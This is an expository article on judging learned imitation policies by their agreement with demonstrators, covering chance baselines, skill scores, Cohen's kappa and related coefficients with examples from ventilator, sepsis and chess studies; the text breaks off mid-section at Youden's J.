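# Judging a learned policy by how often it agrees with its demonstrator, and correcting for chance agreement

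## What an agreement score is and what it is used to claim

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from a record of someone else performing it. The record might hold a hospital's treatment decisions, a driver's steering or the moves of online chess players. The demonstrator is the person or system whose decisions are recorded, and the learned policy is the rule the system learns for picking an action in each situation. To check what the system has learned, researchers commonly keep part of the record out of training and test the policy on the situations in that part. The agreement rate is the share of those situations in which the policy picks the same action as the demonstrator. Depending on the field, it is also called accuracy, action matching, move-matching accuracy or clinician agreement.

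The score is easy to obtain because nobody has to let an untested policy treat a patient or drive a car. People use it to support very different claims, from the modest claim that a model can predict a chess player's next move to the ambitious claim that a system has learned what doctors care about.

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

In intensive care, a clinician periodically decides whether to keep a patient on a mechanical ventilator or take them off it. The *state* is the situation as the decision-maker sees it. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, trained a system on such decisions and described the state with 13 features, including heart rate, respiration rate, oxygen saturation and age. The *action* is what the clinician does. A *policy* maps each state to an action, or to a probability for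 each available action. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions, here one patient's stay from admission to discharge.

A *reward* is a number for each step that expresses how good the step was, and the *return* is the total over the trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

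Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each hour on the ventilator subtracts 1 point, a successful removal adds 10, a failed removal subtracts 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Three hours on the ventilator followed by a successful removal give a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. Removing the ventilator an hour earlier gives 6.2 if it works and −10 if it fails. A discount factor near 0 would make only the next hour matter, while one near 1 would give next week almost full weight. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, and it depends on all of these numbers.

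### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning ignores rewards altogether. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: each recorded state is a question, the demonstrator's action is the correct answer, and training adjusts the policy until its answers differ from the correct ones as little as possible. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, write this as a search for the parameters θ that minimise

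$$\sum_{s} \ell\big(\pi_D(s),\, \pi_\theta(s)\big),$$

where π_D is the demonstrator's policy, π_θ the learner's, and ℓ a penalty for the difference between their actions in state s. Most of the literature calls the demonstrator an expert. Gavenski and colleagues prefer "teacher", and they point out that a teacher need not have expert knowledge.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses a driving example to contrast behavioural cloning with inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioural cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection because the demonstrator did, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's driving. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning is a value learner. It typically proposes a reward function, computes the policy that would do best under it, checks how well that policy explains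 the recorded choices, revises the reward function, and repeats.

Yu and colleagues started from seven reward components, which they drew up under the guidance of hospital clinicians. The components cover stable vital signs, sudden changes in them, the removal of the ventilator, time spent off it, removal when the oxygen readings are unsuitable, further hours on it, and going back on. The unknowns were the seven weights. To find them, the method needs a model of how clinicians choose, and Yu and colleagues assumed that under a reward function R the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

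$$e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}.$$

Here Q* is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, and α sets how reliably a clinician picks the better option. The algorithm favours weights that make the clinicians' actual choices probable.

Inferring a reward function is harder than copying the demonstrator's actions, but *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains that a reward function carries over to a changed environment better than a policy does. Even a slight change in how actions lead to outcomes can make a copied policy useless, while the goal behind it may stay the same.

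Both methods produce a policy, so an evaluator can score both the same way. Yu and colleagues trained on 566 hospital admissions and compared the resulting policy with the doctors' actions in another 141. Arora and Doshi call this comparison "learned behavior accuracy" and list it among the standard measures for value learners.

### Computing the score

For N held-out decisions, let s_i be the recorded state, a_i the demonstrator's action in it and π(s_i) the action the learned policy picks. The agreement rate is

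$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s_i) = a_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The states in this formula all come from the record. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) tests software agents that operate a phone offline, by moving along a reference trajectory and comparing the agent's action with the reference action at each step. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) evaluates a policy for robot hands by giving it the recorded observation at 50 evenly spaced frames of each held-out episode. A bad prediction at one frame therefore does not affect what the policy sees at the next.

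The score also depends on which decisions the test set includes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes agreement with human moves as the standard measure for models that emulate human chess play, and reports that its model, Maia-3, reached 57.1% on 884,049 positions. That test set leaves out the opening moves and everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds on the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) tested the same model on newer games. Maia-3 scored 57.46% with similar filtering, and 55.45% when the test included openings, moves made with little time left, and faster and slower forms of the game.

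The agreement rate depends even more on what counts as a single action. Yu and colleagues' policy set the ventilator on or off and chose one of four sedative levels, which makes eight combined actions. For the same patients, its agreement rate with the doctors was 99.7% if an action is the ventilator choice, 54.2% if it is the sedative choice, and 53.9% if it is the combination.

Exact matching fails when actions are continuous, because two people aiming at the same button will rarely touch the same pixel. One remedy is to count nearby actions as matching. *Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset for phone-operating agents, treats two taps as equal if the distance between them is at most 14% of the screen, or if both fall inside the same on-screen element after its outline is enlarged. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) keeps the 14% radius for one of its scores, but counts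 a step as a success only if the click lands inside the target element. On a screen seven centimetres wide, 14% is about a centimetre, so a click on a neighbouring button can fall within the radius without counting as a success.

The other remedy is to measure a distance instead of counting matches. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, train robot-arm policies that output 30 successive target joint positions at a time. Their "validation action error" is the L2 distance (straight-line distance extended to many dimensions) between the predicted block of targets and the demonstrated one. Lower is better, and there is no equivalent of 100%. The size of the error depends on what the action consists of. For driving, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) considers both the amounts of steering, throttle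 and brake and the points on the map that the car should pass through next. An error in the control amounts can't easily be converted into an error in the map points, or the reverse.

Some policies choose at random, with a probability for each action. For these the natural score is the average probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

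If the policy draws its actions from its own probabilities, its expected agreement rate is the average probability it gives to the demonstrator's actions. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, call this expected accuracy and report it for chess alongside top-move accuracy, which measures how often the policy's most probable move matches the human's. The two scores can differ widely. A policy that gives the human's move a probability of 51% in every position has a top-move accuracy of 100% and an expected accuracy of 51%. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, reports both kinds of score for a policy that doses fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The policy agreed with clinicians on 68.68% of decisions and gave their actions an average probability of 0.5741. The choice of score can also affect which model looks better. When Siu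 and Istead trained a version of their model further with information about the clock, expected accuracy rose in several tests, but top-move accuracy fell somewhat.

### Three claims that rest on the same number

The least demanding claim is that the policy predicts the demonstrator. In human-like chess, this is the whole aim. Dziwniel and Lu want a model that plays like a person of a given strength, including the mistakes, for use in sparring partners, coaching tools and cheat detection. Agreement on held-out positions is direct evidence that a model predicts human moves. Their largest model matched 56.79% of human moves, compared with 55.45% for Maia-3, on nearly 1.5 million positions from games more recent than either model's training data.

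Even to assess this claim, a reader needs both the percentage and the score that a trivial policy, one that uses little or nothing of the current situation, would have got on the same positions. Policies with similar agreement rates can also behave very differently. Dziwniel and Lu trained two smaller models that were alike except that only one received the clock as an input, and their agreement rates differed by just 0.73 percentage points. Human play gets much worse when less than 5% of the time remains. The model with the clock tracked that decline closely, while the one without it played better than the humans by an average of 14.9 centipawns a move (a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, the unit in which chess engines measure how bad a mistake is).

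A stronger claim is that the policy would perform well when run. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* aims to use a policy's errors on recordings of safe driving to estimate how it will drive a car. Allshire and colleagues use offline errors to choose among minor design options because trying each one on a real robot would take too long. They warn that these errors cannot reliably predict success rates or reveal how a policy fails. Gavenski and colleagues think accuracy gives no useful information about how an agent performs its task.

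To support this claim, an evaluator needs to know at least how good the demonstrator was and how much harm each disagreement would do. A fatal disagreement lowers the agreement rate as much as a harmless one. The rate also doesn't measure how the policy handles situations created by its own actions, which may not appear in the record. And to improve on the demonstrator, a policy has to disagree with it somewhere. Wanjari compared two sepsis policies and described the one with the higher overall agreement, 68.68% against 64.16%, as having collapsed into behavioural cloning. The other agreed more often in the last few steps of each patient's record, 86.39% against 75.02%. Wanjari interprets high agreement at that stage, for patients who survived, as a sign that the policy has learned how to discharge patients successfully. That may be so, but a policy that had only learned what clinicians usually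 do at the end of a stay could also have high agreement there.

The most ambitious claim is that the system has learned what the demonstrator values. Yu and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is effective for "discovering clinicians' underlying reward functions". They interpret the inferred weights as showing that doctors give high priority to keeping vital signs within a reasonable range and avoiding additional hours on the ventilator. They support this conclusion with a held-out test of how well the learned policy's actions match the doctors' actions.

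Even a close match of that kind is compatible with more than one account of what the doctors wanted. Good performance does not show which account is right either, because a policy can earn a high return on the wards where it was tested even if the reward function behind it is wrong about why clinicians act as they do. The error would become apparent when the patients or the equipment changed, and coping with such changes is the main reason for inferring a reward. The claim about values therefore needs evidence that rival reward functions fail to explain the same choices, or a direct comparison with the true reward where it is known.

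### Two policies with the same score

In this invented example, a clinician makes 1,000 decisions about patients on ventilators, continuing the current treatment 950 times and changing it 50 times. Policy A always chooses to continue. Policy B, which takes the patient's condition into account, chooses a change in 30 of the 50 cases where the clinician made one and in 30 of the 950 where the clinician continued.

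**Policy A**

| | A: continue | A: change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: continue | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Clinician: change | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

**Policy B**

| | B: continue | B: change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: continue | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Clinician: change | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Policies A and B each agree with the clinician on 950 of 1,000 decisions, an agreement rate of 95%. A's 50 disagreements are all changes it missed. B matched 30 of those changes and missed 20, but it also raised 30 false alarms.

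## Compare the score with policies that ignore the situation

Policy A agrees with the demonstrator 95% of the time without using any information about the patients. An evaluator can calculate such a policy's agreement rate from the demonstrator's record alone, before training anything. A learned policy's score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

### Three trivial policies

Let p_k be the base rate of action k, meaning the share of recorded decisions on which the demonstrator chose it. Suppose a policy picks action k with probability q_k whatever the state. On the decisions where the demonstrator chose k, the policy agrees with probability q_k, so its expected agreement rate is

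$$\sum_k p_k\, q_k.$$

The three usual baselines differ only in how they set the q's. K is the number of available actions.

| Trivial policy | Expected agreement | Ventilator example |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest action | the largest p_k | 95% |
| Random, at the demonstrator's base rates | Σ p_k² | 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% |
| Random, all actions equally likely | 1/K | 50% |

The order is the same for every record, apart from ties. The formula is a weighted average of the base rates, which cannot exceed the largest base rate, so no policy that ignores the state can do better than always taking the most common action. Guessing each action at its base rate never does worse than guessing uniformly, because a sum of squares is smallest when all the shares are equal. "Better than random" is therefore easy to achieve if random means uniform. With 25 possible actions, uniform guessing agrees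 only 4% of the time, even if clinicians choose one of the 25 most of the time.

A fair comparison uses a policy that always takes the most common action in the training data and scores it on the same held-out decisions as the learned policy. Its agreement also depends on how the record divides time into decisions. If a clinician changes a patient's treatment once a day and the record has one decision an hour, "always continue" agrees on 23 decisions out of 24, or 95.8%. With a decision every ten minutes, it agrees on 143 out of 144, or 99.3%, although the clinician's behavior is the same.

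### The skill score

A skill score rescales agreement so that a named baseline gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{baseline agreement}}{1 - \text{baseline agreement}}.$$

Policies A and B both score (0.95 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0 against "always continue". Their 95% agreement scores 0.47 against guessing each action at its base rate and 0.90 against uniform guessing. A skill score without a named baseline is therefore nearly as hard to interpret as a bare percentage. Cohen's kappa, covered in the next section, has the same form, but its baseline also depends on how often the learned policy uses each action.

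A policy can have a skill of 0 and still have learned something. Policy B found 30 of the clinician's 50 changes, which a constant policy could do only by recommending a change for everybody. A policy can even fall below the baseline and still be useful. A Policy C that found 45 of the 50 changes but raised 60 false alarms would agree on 890 + 45 = 935 decisions, giving it a skill of −0.3. Ward staff who want a prompt to re-examine patients might well prefer it to Policy A. When one action dominates the record, the agreement rate is a poor measure of how a policy handles the rest, whether the rate is high or low.

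### The ventilator study

The policy that Yu, Liu and Zhao derived from their inferred reward agreed with the doctors on the ventilator 99.7% of the time, but even a score this high needs a baseline. Yu and colleagues also built four policies from rewards not inferred from the doctors' behaviour. One gave each of the seven reward components the same weight, and the other three used random weights. The same algorithm optimised each policy for its own reward, using the recorded patient data, so none of the four is trivial. They matched the doctors in the test set as follows.

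| Reward weights | Ventilator | Sedative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the doctors | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, first set | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random, second set | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random, third set | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

Inferring the reward raised agreement on the ventilator by a tenth of a percentage point over the equal-weights policy. The test set has about 150,000 ten-minute steps from 141 admissions, so the gain is roughly one step per admission. Against that baseline, the inferred reward has a skill of 0.25 on the ventilator, though the published figures are rounded and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.44. Its skill on sedatives is below 0.01.

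The random-weight policies did much worse, but they are a poor baseline. When there are only two actions, doctors must choose one of them at least half the time, so a policy that always picks that action matches them at least 50% of the time. All three random-weight policies scored below 50% on the ventilator. They do show that a match above 99% isn't automatic, because a policy optimised for a bad enough reward can act very differently from doctors.

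Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, call the near-perfect match unsurprising "since ventilation actions in the training set are binary and sparse". They ask for precision and recall instead, which measure how well a policy handles one chosen action. (They also print the two ventilator figures the other way round, and their 53.5% for the equal-weights policy's sedative choices is, in the original, its score for both choices together.)

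The skill score depends heavily on how rare the actions were, but neither paper reports this base rate. If the more common ventilator setting made up 95% of the record, a 99.7% match would have a skill of 0.94 against a constant policy that always chose that setting. If the setting made up 99% of the record, the skill would be 0.70, and at 99.7% it would be 0.

Yu and colleagues kept only patients who had spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, which is 144 ten-minute steps, and the average test admission has about 1,065 steps. "On" must therefore account for at least about 13% of the test record, so a policy that always chose "off" could not have scored much above 86%. There is no equally firm limit for "always on", but the records run from admission to discharge and the patients left hospital successfully, so they probably didn't spend 99% of that time on a ventilator.

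On this reading, a constant policy probably doesn't explain the 99.7%. "Sparse" describes the switches between on and off better than it describes either setting. The more worrying baseline is a policy that leaves the ventilator at its current setting, which is easy to learn when the state includes that setting.

The follow-up study *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Ren and Dong, 2020) compared an algorithm that only maximises reward with a version that also has a component trained to imitate clinicians. The first matched 99.48% of clinicians' ventilator actions and the second 99.55%, again with the current ventilator status among the inputs. Adding the imitation component made training faster but made almost no difference to the final score.

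Sedatives have four dose levels, so uniform guessing would match 25% of the doctors' choices, and 54% agreement looks respectable by comparison. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) used the same baseline in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, the study that Yu and colleagues built on. Two of their policies each matched about 85% of ventilator choices, but one matched 58% of sedative levels and the other 28%, which they describe as barely above random assignment. Comparing with 25% is enough to show that 28% is poor, but not whether 58% is good, because doctors may use one of the four levels far more than the others.

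The table above may show an example of this. The policy from the third set of random weights matched barely a third of the ventilator choices but still scored 54.1% on sedatives, level with the inferred reward. Perhaps a single dose level makes up about 54% of the record and several policies mostly recommend it, but without the base rates this is a guess.

Base rates could also explain an odd result in the same study. The policy from the inferred reward matched 44.5% of sedative doses for patients whose treatment had gone well, and 63.4% for patients whom doctors had put on the ventilator more than once. Yu and colleagues call the first group expert data and suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. Doctors may simply vary the dose less in the second group, which would raise the score of any policy that favours the usual dose.

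### The U-shaped curve in sepsis

Some evaluators relate disagreement to patient outcomes. They argue that if patients did best when the clinician gave what the policy would have recommended, the recommendations must be good. This method still needs a trivial baseline, even though using a real outcome seems to avoid the problem of base rates.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues tried the method on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, their learned policy recommended a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the difference was zero, which seemed to support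 the policy.

They then drew the same curve for two plainly bad policies, one that picks doses at random and one that never treats anybody. Both curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

The no-treatment policy always recommends zero, so the gap between its recommendation and the dose given is the dose itself. Sicker patients receive larger doses and are more likely to die, so mortality rises with the gap. The curve reflects how ill the patients were and doesn't show whether leaving them untreated would have helped.

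The other two policies give similar curves because of how the researchers grouped the doses. One group was zero, and the other four were quartiles of the doses clinicians gave. Most doses were small and a few were very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical doses in the five groups are 0, 1, 3, 8 and 60 units, and that a very sick patient received 100. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose received is 100, 99, 97 or 92 units for the first four groups. These gaps are almost the same point on the plot, so unless a policy recommends the top group, its curve is close to the curve for no treatment.

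Gottesman and colleagues trace this style of evaluation to earlier work that includes the ventilator study by Prasad and colleagues, who sorted 664 test admissions into six groups by how often the hospital's actions differed from the policy's. Where the two agreed perfectly, no patient had to go back on the ventilator. Patients went back on more often, on average, as disagreement increased, and the group with the most disagreement included a patient who was intubated seven times. Prasad and colleagues treat this as a promising sign for the policy, but patients who recover smoothly may also be easier to predict treatment for. Plotting a no-change or random policy on the same axes would have helped to separate the two explanations.

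Trivial policies have also exposed faults in more sophisticated measures. Importance sampling estimates how a policy would perform by giving more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have done. When Gottesman and colleagues applied one version of it, the policy of never treating anyone appeared to outperform all the others, including the doctors' own. Its estimate was based only on patients who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

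Riachi and colleagues describe a similar result for a system that decides when to order blood tests. Its developers compared it with three random policies, one of which ordered tests at the clinicians' base rate and another only 1% of the time. They estimated that even the 1% policy would yield more information than the clinicians, who ordered more tests. This is hard to believe, and Riachi and colleagues suspect that the developers modelled the clinicians' behaviour poorly. Without the random policies, the fault might have gone unnoticed.

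### Baselines in three treatment papers from 2026

Papers on intensive care still compare learned policies with clinicians in much the same ways. Three from 2026 differ in how much they include trivial policies in the comparison.

Wanjari gives no constant, random or base-rate baseline for the two sepsis policies' agreement with clinicians. For its simulated robots, the paper does report a skill score for returns, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The sepsis decisions have 25 possible actions, so choosing uniformly at random would give 4% agreement, but readers can't work out how often clinicians chose the most common action. The safety measure, about 98% agreement on "extreme" actions, also lacks a baseline. These actions include giving no treatment, which may be very common.

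Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, work with continuous doses of four kinds of drug. They define agreement as 1 minus the average gap between the clinician's dose and the policy's, with each gap divided by the largest recorded dose of that drug. When large doses are rare, even a policy that ignores the patient's condition can score high. If the average dose is 5% of the maximum, a policy that never gives any drug scores 95%.

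They then correlate agreement with death within 30 days of discharge. For a policy trained only to reduce pain, the correlation was 0.119, so patients whose treatment was closer to the policy's recommendations died slightly more often. For a policy trained to reduce both pain and deaths, it was −0.316. They conclude that taking survival into account could be critical for safe policies, but they call the results preliminary and warn that these are associations.

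The sepsis curves suggest an explanation less favorable to the second policy. Agreement with it fell as patients had more serious additional illnesses, and such patients are more likely to die whatever their doctors do. Romero-Hernández and Camara do not include a policy that gives no drugs, which would be a useful check. Agreement with that policy falls whenever a patient receives more drugs, so if the patients who died had received more, agreement with it would also correlate negatively with mortality.

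In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) compare their learned policy with a trivial one that chooses actions uniformly at random. They learn a reward from hospital discharge summaries, measure the average distance between each policy's doses and the clinician's, and relate that distance to several outcomes after adjusting for age, initial severity and other illnesses. Greater distance from their policy was associated with higher mortality and slower recovery. Distance from the random policy had only weak or inconsistent associations with outcomes, both in the main data and in a second hospital's records. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that generic variation in actions doesn't explain the result.

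This is an improvement, but uniform guessing is a weak test here. Suppose a drug has five dose levels, numbered 0 to 4. A uniform random policy is on average 2 levels away from a clinician who gives nothing, 1.2 from one who gives the middle dose, and 2 from one who gives the maximum. This average distance is the same for the most lightly and the most heavily treated patients, so it can hardly track how ill they are. The distance from a no-treatment policy is 0, 2 and 4 levels in the same cases, and would track severity closely.

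The omission matters more for one outcome, the amount of treatment patients received. Tan and colleagues found that patients whose treatment differed more from the learned policy's advice received much more fluid and vasopressor, and they count this in the policy's favour. But any policy that recommends little treatment will tend to show this pattern, and one that recommends none will show it almost by definition. Their policy favoured minimal treatment for the less severely ill. The adjustment for initial severity helps with the other outcomes, but it can't account for patients who deteriorated later.

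### F1 has a floor too

Since agreement is so easy to inflate when one action dominates, evaluators often switch to a score that concentrates on the rare action. Precision is the share of the policy's recommendations of that action that match the demonstrator. Recall is the share of the demonstrator's uses of it that the policy finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

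In the ventilator example, F1 can be computed for the rare action, "change". Policy B recommended a change 60 times and was right 30 times, a precision of 50%. It matched 30 of the clinician's 50 changes, a recall of 60%, so its F1 is 54.5%. Policy A never recommends a change, so its F1 is 0 by the usual convention, even though both policies have the same agreement rate.

Zero is not the floor, however. If an action has base rate p and a policy recommends it at random with probability q, the policy's precision is about p and its recall about q, which makes its F1 roughly

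$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

Guessing at the base rate (q = p) gives an F1 of p. F1 increases with q, so a policy that ignores the situation scores highest by recommending the action every time, which gives 2p/(1 + p).

| Base rate of the action | F1, guessing at the base rate | F1, always recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 9% | 9% | 16.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 66.7% |

Policy B's F1 of 54.5% is far above the 9.5% that a policy gets by always recommending a change. For an action that the demonstrator takes half the time, the same F1 would be below the 66.7% that a policy gets by always recommending that action.

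Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, score language models with F1 on a task of this kind. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, uses three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. A model receives a user's profile, their history and a new item, such as a video, and predicts what the user will do. For yes-or-no behaviours such as liking or sharing, most of the models they tested had an F1 of 40% or less.

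How poor a score of 40% is depends on how often people like and share things. If they did so 9% of the time, 40% would be well above the score of a model that always predicts a like, with a skill of 0.28 relative to that model. If they did so 25% of the time, that model would also score 40%.

The choice of metric also changes which trivial policy scores better. At a base rate of 9%, always predicting "no like" agrees with users 91% of the time and has an F1 of 0, while always predicting "like" agrees 9% of the time and has an F1 of 16.5%. Chen and colleagues found that language models consistently overestimate how often people act. When the behaviour is rare, overestimating it lowers the agreement rate sharply but can raise F1.

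## Correct the score for chance: kappa and the alternatives

The baselines so far depend only on the demonstrator's record, so they are the same for every learned policy. But policies differ in how often they use each action. Policy B recommends 60 changes in 1,000 decisions, and a few of them would match the clinician's changes even if it placed them at random.

To find out how many, we can randomly shuffle B's recommendations among the patients. The shuffled policy still recommends 60 changes. On average, 60 × 50/1,000 = 3 of these fall on decisions where the clinician also made a change, and 940 × 950/1,000 = 893 of the "continue" recommendations match the clinician's. The shuffled policy therefore agrees with the clinician on an average of 896 decisions, while the real Policy B agrees on 950.

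Cohen's kappa is a skill score with this shuffled policy as its baseline. As Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recount, Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters who sort the same cases into unordered categories. As before, p_k is the demonstrator's base rate for action k, and q_k is now the share of decisions on which the learned policy chose it. These shares are the table's margins, its row and column totals divided by the number of decisions. With P_o for the observed agreement rate and P_e for chance agreement,

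$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k.$$

For Policy B, P_e = 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.896, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.896)/(1 − 0.896) = 0.054/0.104, or about 0.52. Per 1,000 decisions, a shuffled version of B would disagree with the demonstrator 104 times on average, while B disagrees 50 times, a reduction of 54. Shuffling Policy A changes nothing, because all its recommendations are the same. Its chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, equal to its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

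### Unrelated choices give a kappa of zero

P_e is the expected agreement of a policy that ignores the situation, and kappa removes this agreement from the score. If the policy's choice is statistically independent of the demonstrator's, the probability that both choose action k is p_k q_k. Summing over all actions gives an expected agreement of Σ p_k q_k, which is P_e, so the numerator of kappa is zero on average.

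In a finite test set, the kappa of such a policy will scatter around 0, but its raw agreement can still be high. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page, gives a table in which two observers with independent ratings agree on 68% of subjects.

The converse holds only when there are two actions. Suppose a demonstrator uses three actions equally often, and a policy always matches the first but swaps the other two. The policy agrees a third of the time, and chance agreement is also a third, so kappa is 0. Kappa measures only matching, so it misses that the policy's choice always determines the demonstrator's.

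A positive kappa doesn't mean that a policy beats the best trivial policy. Policy B has a kappa of 0.52, but its skill against "always continue" is 0. Kappa's baseline is the agreement expected from recommending 60 changes at random, which is 89.6%, lower than the 95% from recommending none.

### Other meanings of chance

Several other coefficients also have the form (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e) and differ only in how they calculate P_e. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* compares them by how each models two raters who choose at random.

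**Scott's pi** averages the two parties' base rates and uses the result for both. The clinician chose "change" on 5% of decisions and Policy B on 6%, so the pooled rate is 5.5%. Chance agreement is 0.945² + 0.055² = 0.89605, and pi is 0.519. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, notes that pooling does not require the two parties to have the same base rates. The pooled rate is the probability that a randomly chosen rater puts a randomly chosen case in the category.

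Pi's chance term exceeds kappa's by

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - q_k}{2}\right)^2,$$

so pi can never be higher than kappa. For Policy B the gap is only 0.00005. It grows as the margins move apart: in one of Gwet's examples, two raters agree on 60 of 100 subjects, but one calls 60 of them positive and the other only 30. Kappa is 0.26 and pi is 0.19.

**Krippendorff's alpha** also pools the margins, but it is written in terms of disagreement:

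$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For Policy B, the 2,000 pooled choices consist of 1,890 "continue" and 110 "change". Two choices drawn without replacement differ with probability 2 × 1,890 × 110/(2,000 × 1,999) = 0.1040, which is D_e. The observed disagreement is 0.05, so alpha is 0.519. With two raters and unordered actions, alpha differs from pi only by a correction for sample size, which hardly matters here. Alpha's main advantage is its flexibility, which helps when different clinicians have reviewed overlapping sets of patients. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) works through cases with any number of observers, missing data and several kinds of scale.

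The choice of margins depends on the comparison. Artstein and Poesio explain that pi and alpha give the agreement expected between arbitrary raters, while kappa gives the agreement expected between the particular raters who produced the data. This favours kappa for comparing a learned policy with the demonstrator it copied, since they are a particular pair. Xie reports in *Agree or Disagree?* that Krippendorff disagrees, arguing that raters in a reliability study should be interchangeable. An evaluator who wants to show that a policy could replace any clinician on the ward has a reason to prefer pi or alpha.

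**Bennett's S** defines chance as uniform guessing, so P_e = 1/K for K actions. With two actions, S = 2P_o − 1, which is 0.90 for Policy B. Medical papers often call the two-action version the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, because it is the value kappa would take at the same agreement rate if both parties used the two actions equally often. S is the same as the previous section's skill score against uniform guessing, so it has the same weakness and also gives Policy A 0.90.

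For **Gwet's AC1**, Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a rater who knows the right category chooses it, and that a rater who doesn't know guesses. Agreement counts as chance agreement only if at least one of the two raters guessed. For two categories, Gwet builds the chance term in three steps.

1. If somebody guessed, the raters agree with probability 1/2.
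2. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it from how evenly they use the categories. If p is the pooled rate of one category, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1.
3. Multiplying the two gives P_e = 2p(1 − p).

For Policy B, the estimated share of decisions that involve a guess is 4 × 0.055 × 0.945 = 20.8%. Half of that is 10.4%, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.10395)/(1 − 0.10395) = 0.944.

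With two actions, AC1's chance term is 1 minus that of Scott's pi. Pi's chance agreement is therefore high where AC1's is low, and the two are equal only when the pooled rate is one half. The second step is the weak one for a learned policy, because uneven use of the actions is poor evidence that nobody guessed. Policy A, for example, always chooses the same action, regardless of the patient.

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) recommends Bangdiwala's statistic, which does not use the formula the other indices share. It is the sum of the squared agreement counts, one for each action, divided by the sum of the products of each action's row and column totals. For Policy B, it is (920² + 30²)/(950 × 940 + 50 × 60) = 0.946. It is harder to interpret than kappa because a policy unrelated to the demonstrator does not score a fixed 0.

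### Scores for each action

The remaining measures are calculated separately for each action, using the cases where the demonstrator chose it. Policy B's recall is 60% for "change" and 920/950 = 96.8% for "continue". In medical testing, these two numbers are called the sensitivity and the specificity.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the recalls, so each action counts equally however rare it is. Policy B scores 78.4%. A policy that ignores the situation and picks action k with probability q_k has an expected recall of q_k for that action. The q's add up to 1, so its expected balanced accuracy over K actions is 1/K, or 50% with two actions, regardless of the base rates or the probabilities it uses.

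**Youden's J**, also called informedness, rescales balanced accuracy so that this baseline becomes 0:

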